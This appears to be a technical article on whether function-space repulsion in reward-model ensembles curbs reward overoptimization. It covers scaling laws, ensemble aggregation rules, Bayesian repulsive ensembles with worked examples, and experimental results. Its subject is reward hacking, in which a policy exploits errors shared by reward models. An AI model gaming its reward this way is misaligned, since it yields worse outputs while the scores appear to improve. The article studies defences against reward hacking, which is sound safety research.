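# Whether function-space repulsion in reward model ensembles curbs reward overoptimization

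## Reward overoptimization and the use of several reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Developers train it on human or synthetic preferences because paying people to judge every output of a language model would cost too much. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the score is only an estimate, optimization favours whatever the reward model overrates, and past some point the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking.

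One defence against reward overoptimization is to train an ensemble of several reward models and lower a response's score when the members disagree about it. In a plain ensemble, the members differ only by random seed or data sample. Function-space repulsion adds a term to the training objective that pushes the members' outputs apart on chosen inputs. Whether this makes an ensemble harder to exploit is an open question, and the answer depends on how reward models go wrong.

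### From preference pairs to an optimized policy

Preference data come as a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links such choices to scores. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

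where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, this amounts to minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the data. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the data leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, a nuisance once anyone compares the scores of several models.

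The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-$n$, which needs no further training. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt $x$, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization. Researchers usually measure the strength of optimization by the KL divergence of the distribution of returned responses $\pi$ from the original policy $\pi_0$, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ over responses $y$ drawn from $\pi$.

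Many papers took this divergence to equal $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Its true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound is close to the true value when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below one, as is normal for long free-form answers. By the formula, 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and 60,000 samples to about 10, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

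Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The standard objective, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also use, subtracts a penalty for distance from the expected score:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, in which the exponential magnifies small scoring errors. If the reward model overrates a response by one point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the error multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing that response rather than a correctly scored one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

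### The gold and proxy experiments

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of responses, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which labelled the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They used 100,000 of these comparisons, with a tenth held back for validation, to train and test proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

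The proxy score kept climbing. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d),$$

with constants that depend on the proxy's size and data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it held, so it was a genuine prediction. Larger proxies and more data made the fall milder, though below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size stayed near chance. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the curve at all in these runs. It made the policy stop earlier along it, a result the researchers thought might be sensitive to their settings.

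Gao and colleagues' explanation of the fall in gold reward matters for ensembles. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the fall, because selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold reward, though by less than the proxy score.

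Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, and later work has extended and qualified them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 stand in for the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold and proxy design to test how the peak depends on the amount of preference data $M$. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and $n$ up to 8,192. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ is the KL budget, and the measured peaks fit $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fit about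 as well, so the slowness of the growth is better established than its exact form. This suggests that a safe KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data, and that collecting more comparisons postpones the peak slowly. Under the square-root law, raising the best achievable gain by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often current reward models fail like this at modest $n$, using 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. Even selection by the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model lowered the share of correct programs there by 0.076 compared with taking a response at random. But best-of-n depends only on the very top of the score distribution, and at $n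 = 64$ about half of the winners already come from above the 99th percentile, so good results at 32 samples give no assurance about thousands of samples, let alone about reinforcement learning.

Gui and colleagues also prove that when a reward model's errors vary most on bad responses, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even if the errors are Gaussian. To prevent this, an ensemble's penalty on disagreement would have to lower the scores of those responses.

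### What several models can reveal

A score can be unreliable because the labels behind it are noisy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, and they flipped a quarter of their synthetic labels to imitate this. Aouad and colleagues instead drew labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels. If people split 60 to 40 over two answers, more data will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it. This is called aleatoric uncertainty.

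A score can also be unreliable because the training data contain too little information about responses like the one being scored. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more comparisons of such responses would reduce it. A single reward model does not reveal this uncertainty, because it outputs one number whether or not its training data included similar responses.

Disagreement among several reward models can indicate where their scores are poorly supported by data. Where comparisons are plentiful, every model has to fit them, so the models give similar scores, even on pairs where preferences split 60-40. Where comparisons are missing, the scores depend on chance factors such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so they can differ widely between models. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this effect with 25 reward models for each task and model size, built from five pretraining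 seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. On held-out data from two preference tasks, the accuracy of the 25 models had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of the same 16 responses more than half of the time, and agreement fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

Wide disagreement among ensemble members shows that the data did not determine the score, but agreement can arise either because the data determined it or because the members generalize alike. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, all members start from the same pretrained network and are trained on the same data, including the mislabelled pairs. They differ only in the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. Members this similar are unlikely to cover the whole range of functions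 consistent with the data, and repulsion is meant to widen the range they cover.

### Rules for combining the scores

An ensemble still has to produce one number for each response. The mean is the obvious choice, but it is not cautious: as Coste and colleagues point out, one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average up enough for the policy to exploit. The median ignores a lone outlier. The minimum protects against overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, at the price of ignoring everything the others contribute. In between lies the disagreement penalty,

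$$R(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $s$ the spread of the members' scores. Coste and colleagues use the variance for $s$, Eisenstein and colleagues the standard deviation. It is a case of a more general recipe in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which subtracts a multiple of any suitable uncertainty estimate before best-of-n picks its winner.

The rules can part company completely. In this invented example, five members score four responses, and bold marks each rule's choice.

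| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 4, 3, 2 | **5.8** | 4 | 2 | 2.3 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 3, 0 | 4.8 | **7** | 0 | 1.9 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | **4** | 4.0 |
| D | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 3 | **4.2** |

A has the highest mean because two members score it very highly. D wins under the penalty because four members score it highly and the fifth scores it only a little lower. The size of the penalty also matters. Subtracting the full variance instead of the standard deviation lowers D's score to 3.96, just below C's.

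*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that three of these rules are cases of one pessimistic score, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. The score is derived by assuming an adversary who can shift the distribution of plausible rewards downwards, subject to a penalty on each shift that grows with $\beta$. The score approaches the mean as $\beta$ becomes very large and the minimum as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the plausible rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming how wrong the reward model might be. The paper also warns that the variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and that a variance computed from five members has a relative error of about 71% even under ideal Gaussian sampling.

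No rule of this kind helps against an error that all members share. Adding four points to each of C's scores makes C win in every column of the table, with a disagreement of zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) states more generally that averaging provably reduces reward hacking when the members' errors cancel out, but that an ensemble with a common bias converges to the policy that suits that bias.

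### The chain of claims behind repulsion

The argument for function-space repulsion depends on three conditions. First, repulsion must make the ensemble members differ away from the training data, on the kinds of response that an optimized policy will reach, without worsening their fit to the training preferences. Second, the resulting disagreement must be larger where the ensemble overrates a response than where it scores the response correctly. Third, a penalty on that disagreement must keep the policy away from overrated responses while still letting it find better ones.

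Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. Ensemble members might differ only on the repulsion inputs, the prompts and responses where training compares them, and stay alike elsewhere. They might differ everywhere, including on good responses, so that the penalty only discourages novelty. Or their disagreement might be a valid warning but too noisy, or given too little weight, to offset a high mean score. No published experiment appears to have trained language reward models with function-space repulsion and then optimized a policy against them, so the available evidence tests one link at a time, and much of it comes from other kinds of model.

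There are three competing views of what that evidence means. On the Bayesian view, independently trained members learn functions that are too similar, and repulsion adds the missing uncertainty. A second view, which draws on experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, is that members must be pretrained separately to be usefully diverse, because those that share a pretrained network make many of the same errors. The most sceptical view is that disagreement between members cannot reveal the errors they share, however they were made. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a version of this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, showing that without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions, no analysis of the members' scores can distinguish an error common to all of them from a real difference in quality.

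## The case for repulsion as Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics supplies a standard for how far the members of an ensemble ought to disagree. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over the network's weights $w$ that states which settings are plausible before any data arrive. Given preference data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule assigns each setting the posterior probability

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w).$$

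For a reward model, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the recorded choices. Two settings of $w$ with the same prior probability and the same likelihood have the same posterior probability, even if they score other responses very differently. The spread of a response's scores under the posterior is therefore the epistemic uncertainty that a disagreement penalty should subtract.

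An ensemble whose members were random draws from the posterior would estimate that spread. Ordinary training instead moves each member to a nearby peak of the posterior, without ensuring that the share of members in a region matches the region's probability.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) argue in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* that this gap does practical harm. They attribute a plain ensemble's diversity to random initial weights, the noise of training on small batches, and the number of local optima training can reach. Two members may learn the same function, in which case the second adds computation but no information. They expect this problem to grow with network size, citing work by Geiger and colleagues in which an ensemble's test error approached that of a single network as the number of parameters increased. Their intuition is that a local minimum has to curve upwards in every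 direction, which becomes less likely as the number of directions grows, so a large network's starting point has less influence on where it ends. Reward models that initially differ only in the final scoring layer, like those of Coste and colleagues, have even less variety.

The proposed remedy is to push the ensemble members apart during training. Negative correlation learning, an older technique, also trains the members jointly, but its goal is for their errors to cancel in the average, whereas the goal of Bayesian repulsion is the right amount of spread among their predictions.

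### Attraction and repulsion between particles

The force comes from a general method of Bayesian inference. Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, keep a set of $n$ candidate settings, called particles, and move them all together until they approximate the posterior. In an ensemble, each particle is one member. A kernel $k(w, w')$ measures how close two particles are. The usual choice is

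$$k(w,w') = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{h}\lVert w - w'\rVert^2\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly it falls. At each step, particle $i$ moves a small distance in the direction

$$\phi(w_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\underbrace{k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\log p(w_j \mid \mathcal{D})}_{\text{attracting}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)}_{\text{repelling}}\Big].$$

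The attracting term points uphill on the posterior by averaging the gradients of all particles, weighted by closeness. Nearby particles therefore influence each other's direction, while an isolated particle mostly follows its own gradient. With the kernel above, the repelling term is $\frac{2}{h}(w_i - w_j)\,k(w_j,w_i)$ for each neighbour $j$. This vector points from the neighbour to the particle, so it pushes the two apart, and it fades when they are far apart.

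Liu and Wang derived the formula above, including its repulsion term, by finding the small, smooth displacement of the particles that most quickly reduces the KL divergence between the particles' distribution and the posterior, under a size limit that depends on the kernel. (This divergence describes the ensemble, not how far a policy has moved.) The formula uses the posterior only through the gradient of its log, so the normalizing constant, an intractable integral over all possible weights, drops out.

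With a single particle, the repulsion vanishes and the method becomes ordinary training. The repulsion also vanishes as the bandwidth shrinks to zero, and each particle then trains independently, as in a plain ensemble.

### Different weights, same function

Applied directly to the weights of a neural network, the method has a serious flaw. Take a tiny network with two hidden units,

$$f(x) = v_1 \max(0, u_1 x) + v_2 \max(0, u_2 x),$$

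and compare the weights $(u_1, v_1, u_2, v_2) = (2, 1, 4, 3)$ with $(4, 3, 2, 1)$. The second setting merely swaps the two units, so both compute exactly the same function. Yet the distance between them is 4, and with $h = 1$ the kernel value is $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. By this measure the two members are already far apart, and the repulsion between them is practically zero.

Reordering the units in a hidden layer of 50 gives $50!$ such copies, about $3 \times 10^{64}$, all of which compute the same function. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2019) point out in *Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* that an ensemble can place each member on a different copy. The ensemble would then look like a good approximation to the posterior over weights, but its predictions would be no better than those of a single network.

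Developers often fine-tune language models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add the product $BA$ of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. This parameterization is redundant because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ gives the same product. Repulsion between adapter weights could therefore push the ensemble members' weights apart without changing any of their scores.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the functions themselves as the particles. A function has infinitely many values, so they compare members only on a batch of inputs $\mathbf{x}$, where member $i$ has the output vector $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. They compute the attracting and repelling terms for these vectors, then translate the desired change in outputs into a change in weights:

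$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \epsilon\, J_i^{\top}\,\phi\big(f_i(\mathbf{x})\big), \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{x})}{\partial w_i}.$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. Backpropagation already multiplies the error signal at the output layer by the transpose of this matrix, so the method adds the repulsion to that signal. Part of each batch comes from the labelled training data. The rest can come from any distribution of inputs, including unlabelled examples from the domain where the model will be used. The choice of distribution matters a good deal for reward models.

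Their experiments used small networks. On a curve-fitting task with 20 noisy points and a gap in the middle, an ensemble of 50 networks with function-space repulsion gave roughly the same uncertainty as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the reference. Repulsion between weights severely underestimated the uncertainty, and the underestimate grew worse with larger networks, until all members computed the same function.

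Two further tests come closer to reward overoptimization. In one, the researchers altered CIFAR-10 photographs by a single gradient step chosen to fool the classifier. An ensemble of eight repelling members classified the altered images more accurately than an ensemble of eight independent ones. This attack resembles a policy exploiting a reward model, since both search for inputs on which the model errs, but one gradient step is a much weaker search than a full run of reinforcement learning.

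The other test used contextual bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and learns only that action's reward. On a task where poor uncertainty estimates lead to large losses, the agent's total loss relative to the best choices was 7.5 with function-space repulsion and 42.2 with networks trained independently on resampled data. On an easier task the independent networks did better, at 2.7 against 4.4. The extra spread can therefore improve decisions. But a bandit agent uses uncertainty to decide what to try next, and real outcomes then correct its model, whereas a fixed reward model is not corrected while a policy trains on it.

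### Deriving the repulsive update

D'Angelo and Fortuin arrive at a slightly different update. Let $\pi$ be the posterior over functions and $\rho$ the density of the ensemble's members, imagined for now as a continuous cloud. The aim is to make the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \int \rho(f)\,\big(\log\rho(f) - \log\pi(f)\big)\,df$$

as small as possible. A gradient flow does for a whole distribution what gradient descent does for a single point: it follows the steepest route downhill. Here it gives each member the velocity

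$$\frac{df}{dt} = \nabla\log\pi(f) - \nabla\log\rho(f).$$

Ensemble members move towards functions that are probable under the posterior and away from functions where other members are concentrated. Their distribution stops changing when these two forces balance everywhere, which happens when its density $\rho$ equals the posterior $\pi$. Without repulsion, every member would move to a peak of the posterior.

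A real ensemble has only $n$ members and no continuous density, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate one. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on each member and averages the bumps, $\hat\rho(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j k(f, f_j)$. The gradient of its logarithm is the sum of the kernel gradients divided by the sum of the kernel values, which turns the flow into a usable step:

$$f_i \leftarrow f_i + \epsilon\left(\nabla\log\pi(f_i) - \frac{\sum_{j}\nabla_{f_i}k(f_i,f_j)}{\sum_{j}k(f_i,f_j)}\right).$$

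The division normalizes the repulsion and ties it to the posterior. An arbitrary multiple of the kernel gradients would also push members apart, but not towards any particular distribution. Like Wang and colleagues, D'Angelo and Fortuin train networks by evaluating the kernel on a batch of training inputs and multiplying the whole bracket by $J_i^{\top}$. Unlike the earlier methods, theirs does not blend each member's posterior gradient with those of its neighbours. They consider blending risky when distances on one batch poorly reflect how different two functions are.

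The same repulsion can be implemented by adding $\log\sum_j k(f_i,\hat f_j)$ to member $i$'s training loss, because the normalized force is the downhill direction of that quantity when the other members' outputs $\hat f_j$ are treated as constants. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review of methods for estimating uncertainty, describes current practice in a similar way, with a factor $\beta$ that sets the strength of the repulsion. The derivation requires $\beta = 1$, but in practice researchers tune $\beta$ to get the diversity they want.

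That freedom weakens the Bayesian claim, because the derivation fixes how strong the repulsion should be relative to the data. When the loss is an average over $N$ training examples, the repulsion term has weight $1/N$, or 0.00002 for 50,000 comparisons. An ensemble that needs much stronger repulsion to become diverse may still be useful, but it no longer approximates the posterior of the stated model.

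### One step by hand

Suppose two members score the same two responses. The first gives them 1.0 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The outputs differ by $(0.2, -0.2)$, a squared distance of 0.08, so with bandwidth $h = 0.1$ the kernel value is $e^{-0.08/0.1} = e^{-0.8} \approx 0.449$.

The gradient of the kernel with respect to the first member's outputs is

$$-\frac{2}{0.1}\,(0.2,\,-0.2)\times 0.449 \approx (-1.80,\, +1.80).$$

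The first member's kernel value with itself is 1, so the normalizing sum is $1 + 0.449 = 1.449$. The gradient of that self-term is zero, so dividing the gradient of its kernel with the second member by the sum and reversing the sign gives a force of about $(+1.24, -1.24)$ on the first member. The force on the second member is equal and opposite. A step of 0.05 would move the scores to about (1.06, 0.14) and (0.74, 0.46). The mean scores don't change, and the gap between the members' scores on each response widens from 0.20 to 0.32.

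Preference data counteract the repulsion. Suppose annotators chose the first response over the second. The second member scores the first response only 0.4 higher, so each such comparison pushes its scores by $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40$ in the direction $(+1, -1)$, while the repulsion pushes them by 1.24 the other way. Three comparisons almost cancel the repulsion, and four outweigh it. Where there are no comparisons, only the prior limits how far the members drift apart.

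The outputs would not move by exactly these amounts, because the step changes weights that all the scores share. A weight change of $\epsilon J_i^{\top}v$ changes the outputs on the batch by about $\epsilon J_i J_i^{\top} v$ and also shifts scores on inputs outside the batch. How far repulsion on one set of responses spreads to others therefore depends on how the network generalizes.

### What the guarantee requires

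D'Angelo and Fortuin's convergence result holds only in the limit of infinitely many ensemble members, where the kernel density estimate becomes exact. Wang and colleagues likewise prove their result for infinitely many particles and a vanishing step size.

A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Let the posterior over a single output be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the ensemble have two members. Trained independently, both end at 0. Under the normalized repulsion they come to rest at $\pm a$, where the pull towards the mean equals the push apart:

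$$a^2 = \frac{h}{4}\log\!\left(\frac{4}{h} - 1\right).$$

With $h = 1$ this puts them at about $\pm 0.52$, and no bandwidth puts them beyond about $\pm 0.53$. Random draws from the posterior would lie 0.8 from the mean on average. At $h = 2$ or above, the repulsion is too weak to separate the members, and both return to 0. So two members do better with repulsion than without it, but their spread still understates the uncertainty, by an amount that depends on the bandwidth, which has no Bayesian meaning. D'Angelo and Fortuin choose the bandwidth from the median distance between members and update it during training, which worked better in their experiments than a fixed value.

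Adding ensemble members reduces the problem. The neural network experiments described here mostly used 8 to 100 members, while Hahami and colleagues' warning about noisy variance estimates concerned ensembles of five.

The prior is a separate difficulty. Where no data constrain the functions, the posterior is the same as the prior, so the members' disagreement on unfamiliar responses can be no better than the prior over scores there. Most of these experiments put a normal distribution on the weights, which implies a distribution over functions that nobody can write down. Wang and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by its means and covariances, while D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate its gradient from samples. D'Angelo and Fortuin's update also accepts a prior stated directly on functions, which they say can improve detection of unfamiliar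 inputs. Stating such a prior for a reward model would require deciding how scores should vary across texts that no annotator has compared.

### Results on unfamiliar images

On one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Fortuin's function-space methods closely matched the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, while plain ensembles and weight-space repulsion missed the uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data. On a two-dimensional classification task, their update avoided the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues' method showed far from the data.

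They then trained ensembles of image classifiers and tested whether the ensembles' uncertainty could pick out unfamiliar images. They trained some ensembles on clothing images from FashionMNIST and used handwritten digits from MNIST as the unfamiliar images. They trained others on animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The detection score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

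They measured uncertainty by entropy and disagreement. Entropy is higher the more evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes, which can happen because the members confidently contradict one another or because they all find an image ambiguous. Disagreement measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average, so doubt that all members share does not raise it. The table gives results for the kernel density version of both repulsions, averaged over five seeds, with 50 members on FashionMNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

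| Training data | Ensemble | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Plain | 0.958 | 0.975 | 91.1% |
| | Weight-space repulsion | 0.960 | 0.970 | 91.2% |
| | Function-space repulsion | 0.971 | 0.980 | 91.3% |
| | Varied regularization | 0.968 | 0.981 | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 0.843 | 0.736 | 85.6% |
| | Weight-space repulsion | 0.838 | 0.735 | 85.9% |
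| | Function-space repulsion | 0.791 | 0.758 | 84.9% |
| | Varied regularization | 0.789 | 0.743 | 84.7% |

On FashionMNIST, function-space repulsion improved every measure. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and harder images, it improved detection by disagreement, but detection by entropy fell by about 0.05 and accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Two other ways of estimating the density gradient gave nearly the same results, scoring 0.792 and 0.795 for detection by entropy and 0.752 and 0.754 for detection by disagreement.

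Disagreement is the more relevant measure for reward models, because a disagreement penalty uses the spread of the members' scores. Function-space repulsion improved detection by disagreement on both data sets, while the weight-space version in the table left it the same or slightly worse, as the argument about redundant weights predicts. The gain was modest. On CIFAR-10, disagreement correctly ranked about 76 of 100 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, instead of 74. The best detector on that data set was still the entropy of the plain ensemble.

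These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title, that pushing outputs apart made disagreement a somewhat better sign that an input is unfamiliar. On CIFAR-10, the other measure of uncertainty became much worse. A closer approximation to a well-chosen posterior should not have worsened it so much, so either the approximation or the prior seems to have fallen short. It is also unclear how much of the gain needed interaction between members. Members of the ensembles with varied regularization trained separately, with different strengths of weight decay, yet these ensembles matched function-space repulsion for disagreement on FashionMNIST and achieved about a third of its gain on CIFAR-10.

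Detecting unfamiliar images also differs from detecting overrated responses. Pictures of house numbers differ from pictures of animals far more obviously than a slightly padded answer differs from a good one, and nobody chose the images for their ability to mislead the ensemble.

The update rule itself may be one source of trouble. A companion study, *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021), compared several forms of Stein variational gradient descent on the same data sets. The function-space form of Wang and colleagues had the best entropy detection among the deterministic methods on FashionMNIST, 0.974 against 0.938 for a plain ensemble. On CIFAR-10 it had the worst, 0.782 against 0.854, and its accuracy was 3.5 points lower. In that form, each member's update passes the other members' gradients back through its own Jacobian, which assumes that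 the same linear map connects weights and outputs everywhere. D'Angelo and colleagues suspect that this approximation breaks down in larger networks.

When they used each gradient's own Jacobian, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, but CIFAR-10 detection was still no better than the plain ensemble's. The approximation cannot explain the fall in the table above, because D'Angelo and Fortuin's update applies each member's Jacobian only to that member's own gradients.

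The most successful variant on CIFAR-10 was a hybrid that averages gradients by closeness in weight space and repels by closeness in function space. Its entropy detection score was 0.861, slightly above the plain ensemble's 0.854, with almost the same accuracy. Adding random noise to the hybrid's updates raised the score to 0.890. However, the hybrid uses two different kernels, so it loses the original method's convergence guarantee. Its performance is evidence that function-space repulsion is useful in practice, but much weaker evidence that it works because it is Bayesian.

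### Interacting ensembles of language models

Research on language models has since turned to ensembles of low-rank adapters, which share one frozen base model and so cost far less than separate networks. The adapter ensemble in *RewardUQ* gives each adapter its own linear scoring head, and the members' scores meet only when the ensemble computes a mean and an uncertainty. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, instead couple the adapters during training. Their loss for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

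$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that adapter $i$ assigns to the response. They call the resulting models $\alpha$-Rényi ensembles, after a family of measures in information theory. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the average of the adapters' separate losses. At $\alpha = 1$ it depends only on how well the adapters predict as a mixture.

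The adapters interact through the training examples, because each adapter's ordinary gradient for an example is multiplied by its share of the total $\sum_j p_j^\alpha$. If two adapters give an example probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, their gradients are multiplied by about 0.71 and 0.29. The adapter that already gives the example the higher probability learns more from it, so the adapters specialize.

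No term in this method compares the adapters' outputs and pushes them apart, so it is not function-space repulsion. The paper offers an optional repulsion based on kernel density estimation, but it acts on the adapters' weights, so rescaling an adapter's two matrices can satisfy it without changing the adapter's output. The supervised fine-tuning experiments omit this repulsion. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues acknowledge that without it, nothing explicitly prevents collapse, and diversity relies heavily on initialization.

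The method was tested on three base models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Eight adapters trained on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, performed nearly the same when $\alpha$ was 0. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the adapters became better at different questions, mainly ones the base model had answered wrongly.

In the experiment closest to reward modelling, the researchers trained ten adapters on preference pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They then sampled twelve responses per adapter to prompts from OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, and used a language model to identify refusals. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which are near the border between harmless and harmful, the variance of refusal rates across adapters roughly doubled when $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.8.

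| Base model | Hard prompts, $\alpha = 0$ | Hard prompts, $\alpha = 0.8$ | Openly harmful prompts, $\alpha = 0$ | Openly harmful prompts, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.054 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.046 |

The average refusal rate on the hard prompts also rose. That increase allows more variance, but not nearly enough to explain a doubling. For Phi-3-mini, the largest variance possible at the observed average grew by only 17%. Training adapters jointly can therefore concentrate disagreement on particular kinds of prompt instead of raising it everywhere, and a disagreement penalty needs this.

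But the coupling spreads the adapters where the recorded preferences conflict and one model cannot satisfy them all, while the Bayesian case for repulsion concerns responses about which the data contain little information. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove that if a single model fits the true distribution perfectly, that model alone minimizes their expected loss, so the objective then does not favor adapters that differ. A reward ensemble built this way might penalize responses that divide annotators, yet its members might all give a high score to a response unlike any the annotators compared. The experiments measured specialization and refusals, and did not optimize a policy against the adapters' scores.

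## The case from cancelling errors, and how it can fail

A second argument for a diversity term is that averaging an ensemble's predictions cancels errors only if its members err in different directions. On this view, training should discourage members from repeating one another's mistakes, even if each becomes a little less accurate. The argument requires neither a prior nor a posterior. It predates Bayesian repulsion by more than two decades, and researchers have since found ways it can fail.

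### The ambiguity decomposition

The exact form of the argument comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for an input whose true value is $t$, and let $\bar f$ be their mean. Write each member's error as $(f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - t)$, square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

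$$\underbrace{(\bar f - t)^2}_{\text{error of the mean}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2}_{\text{average error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

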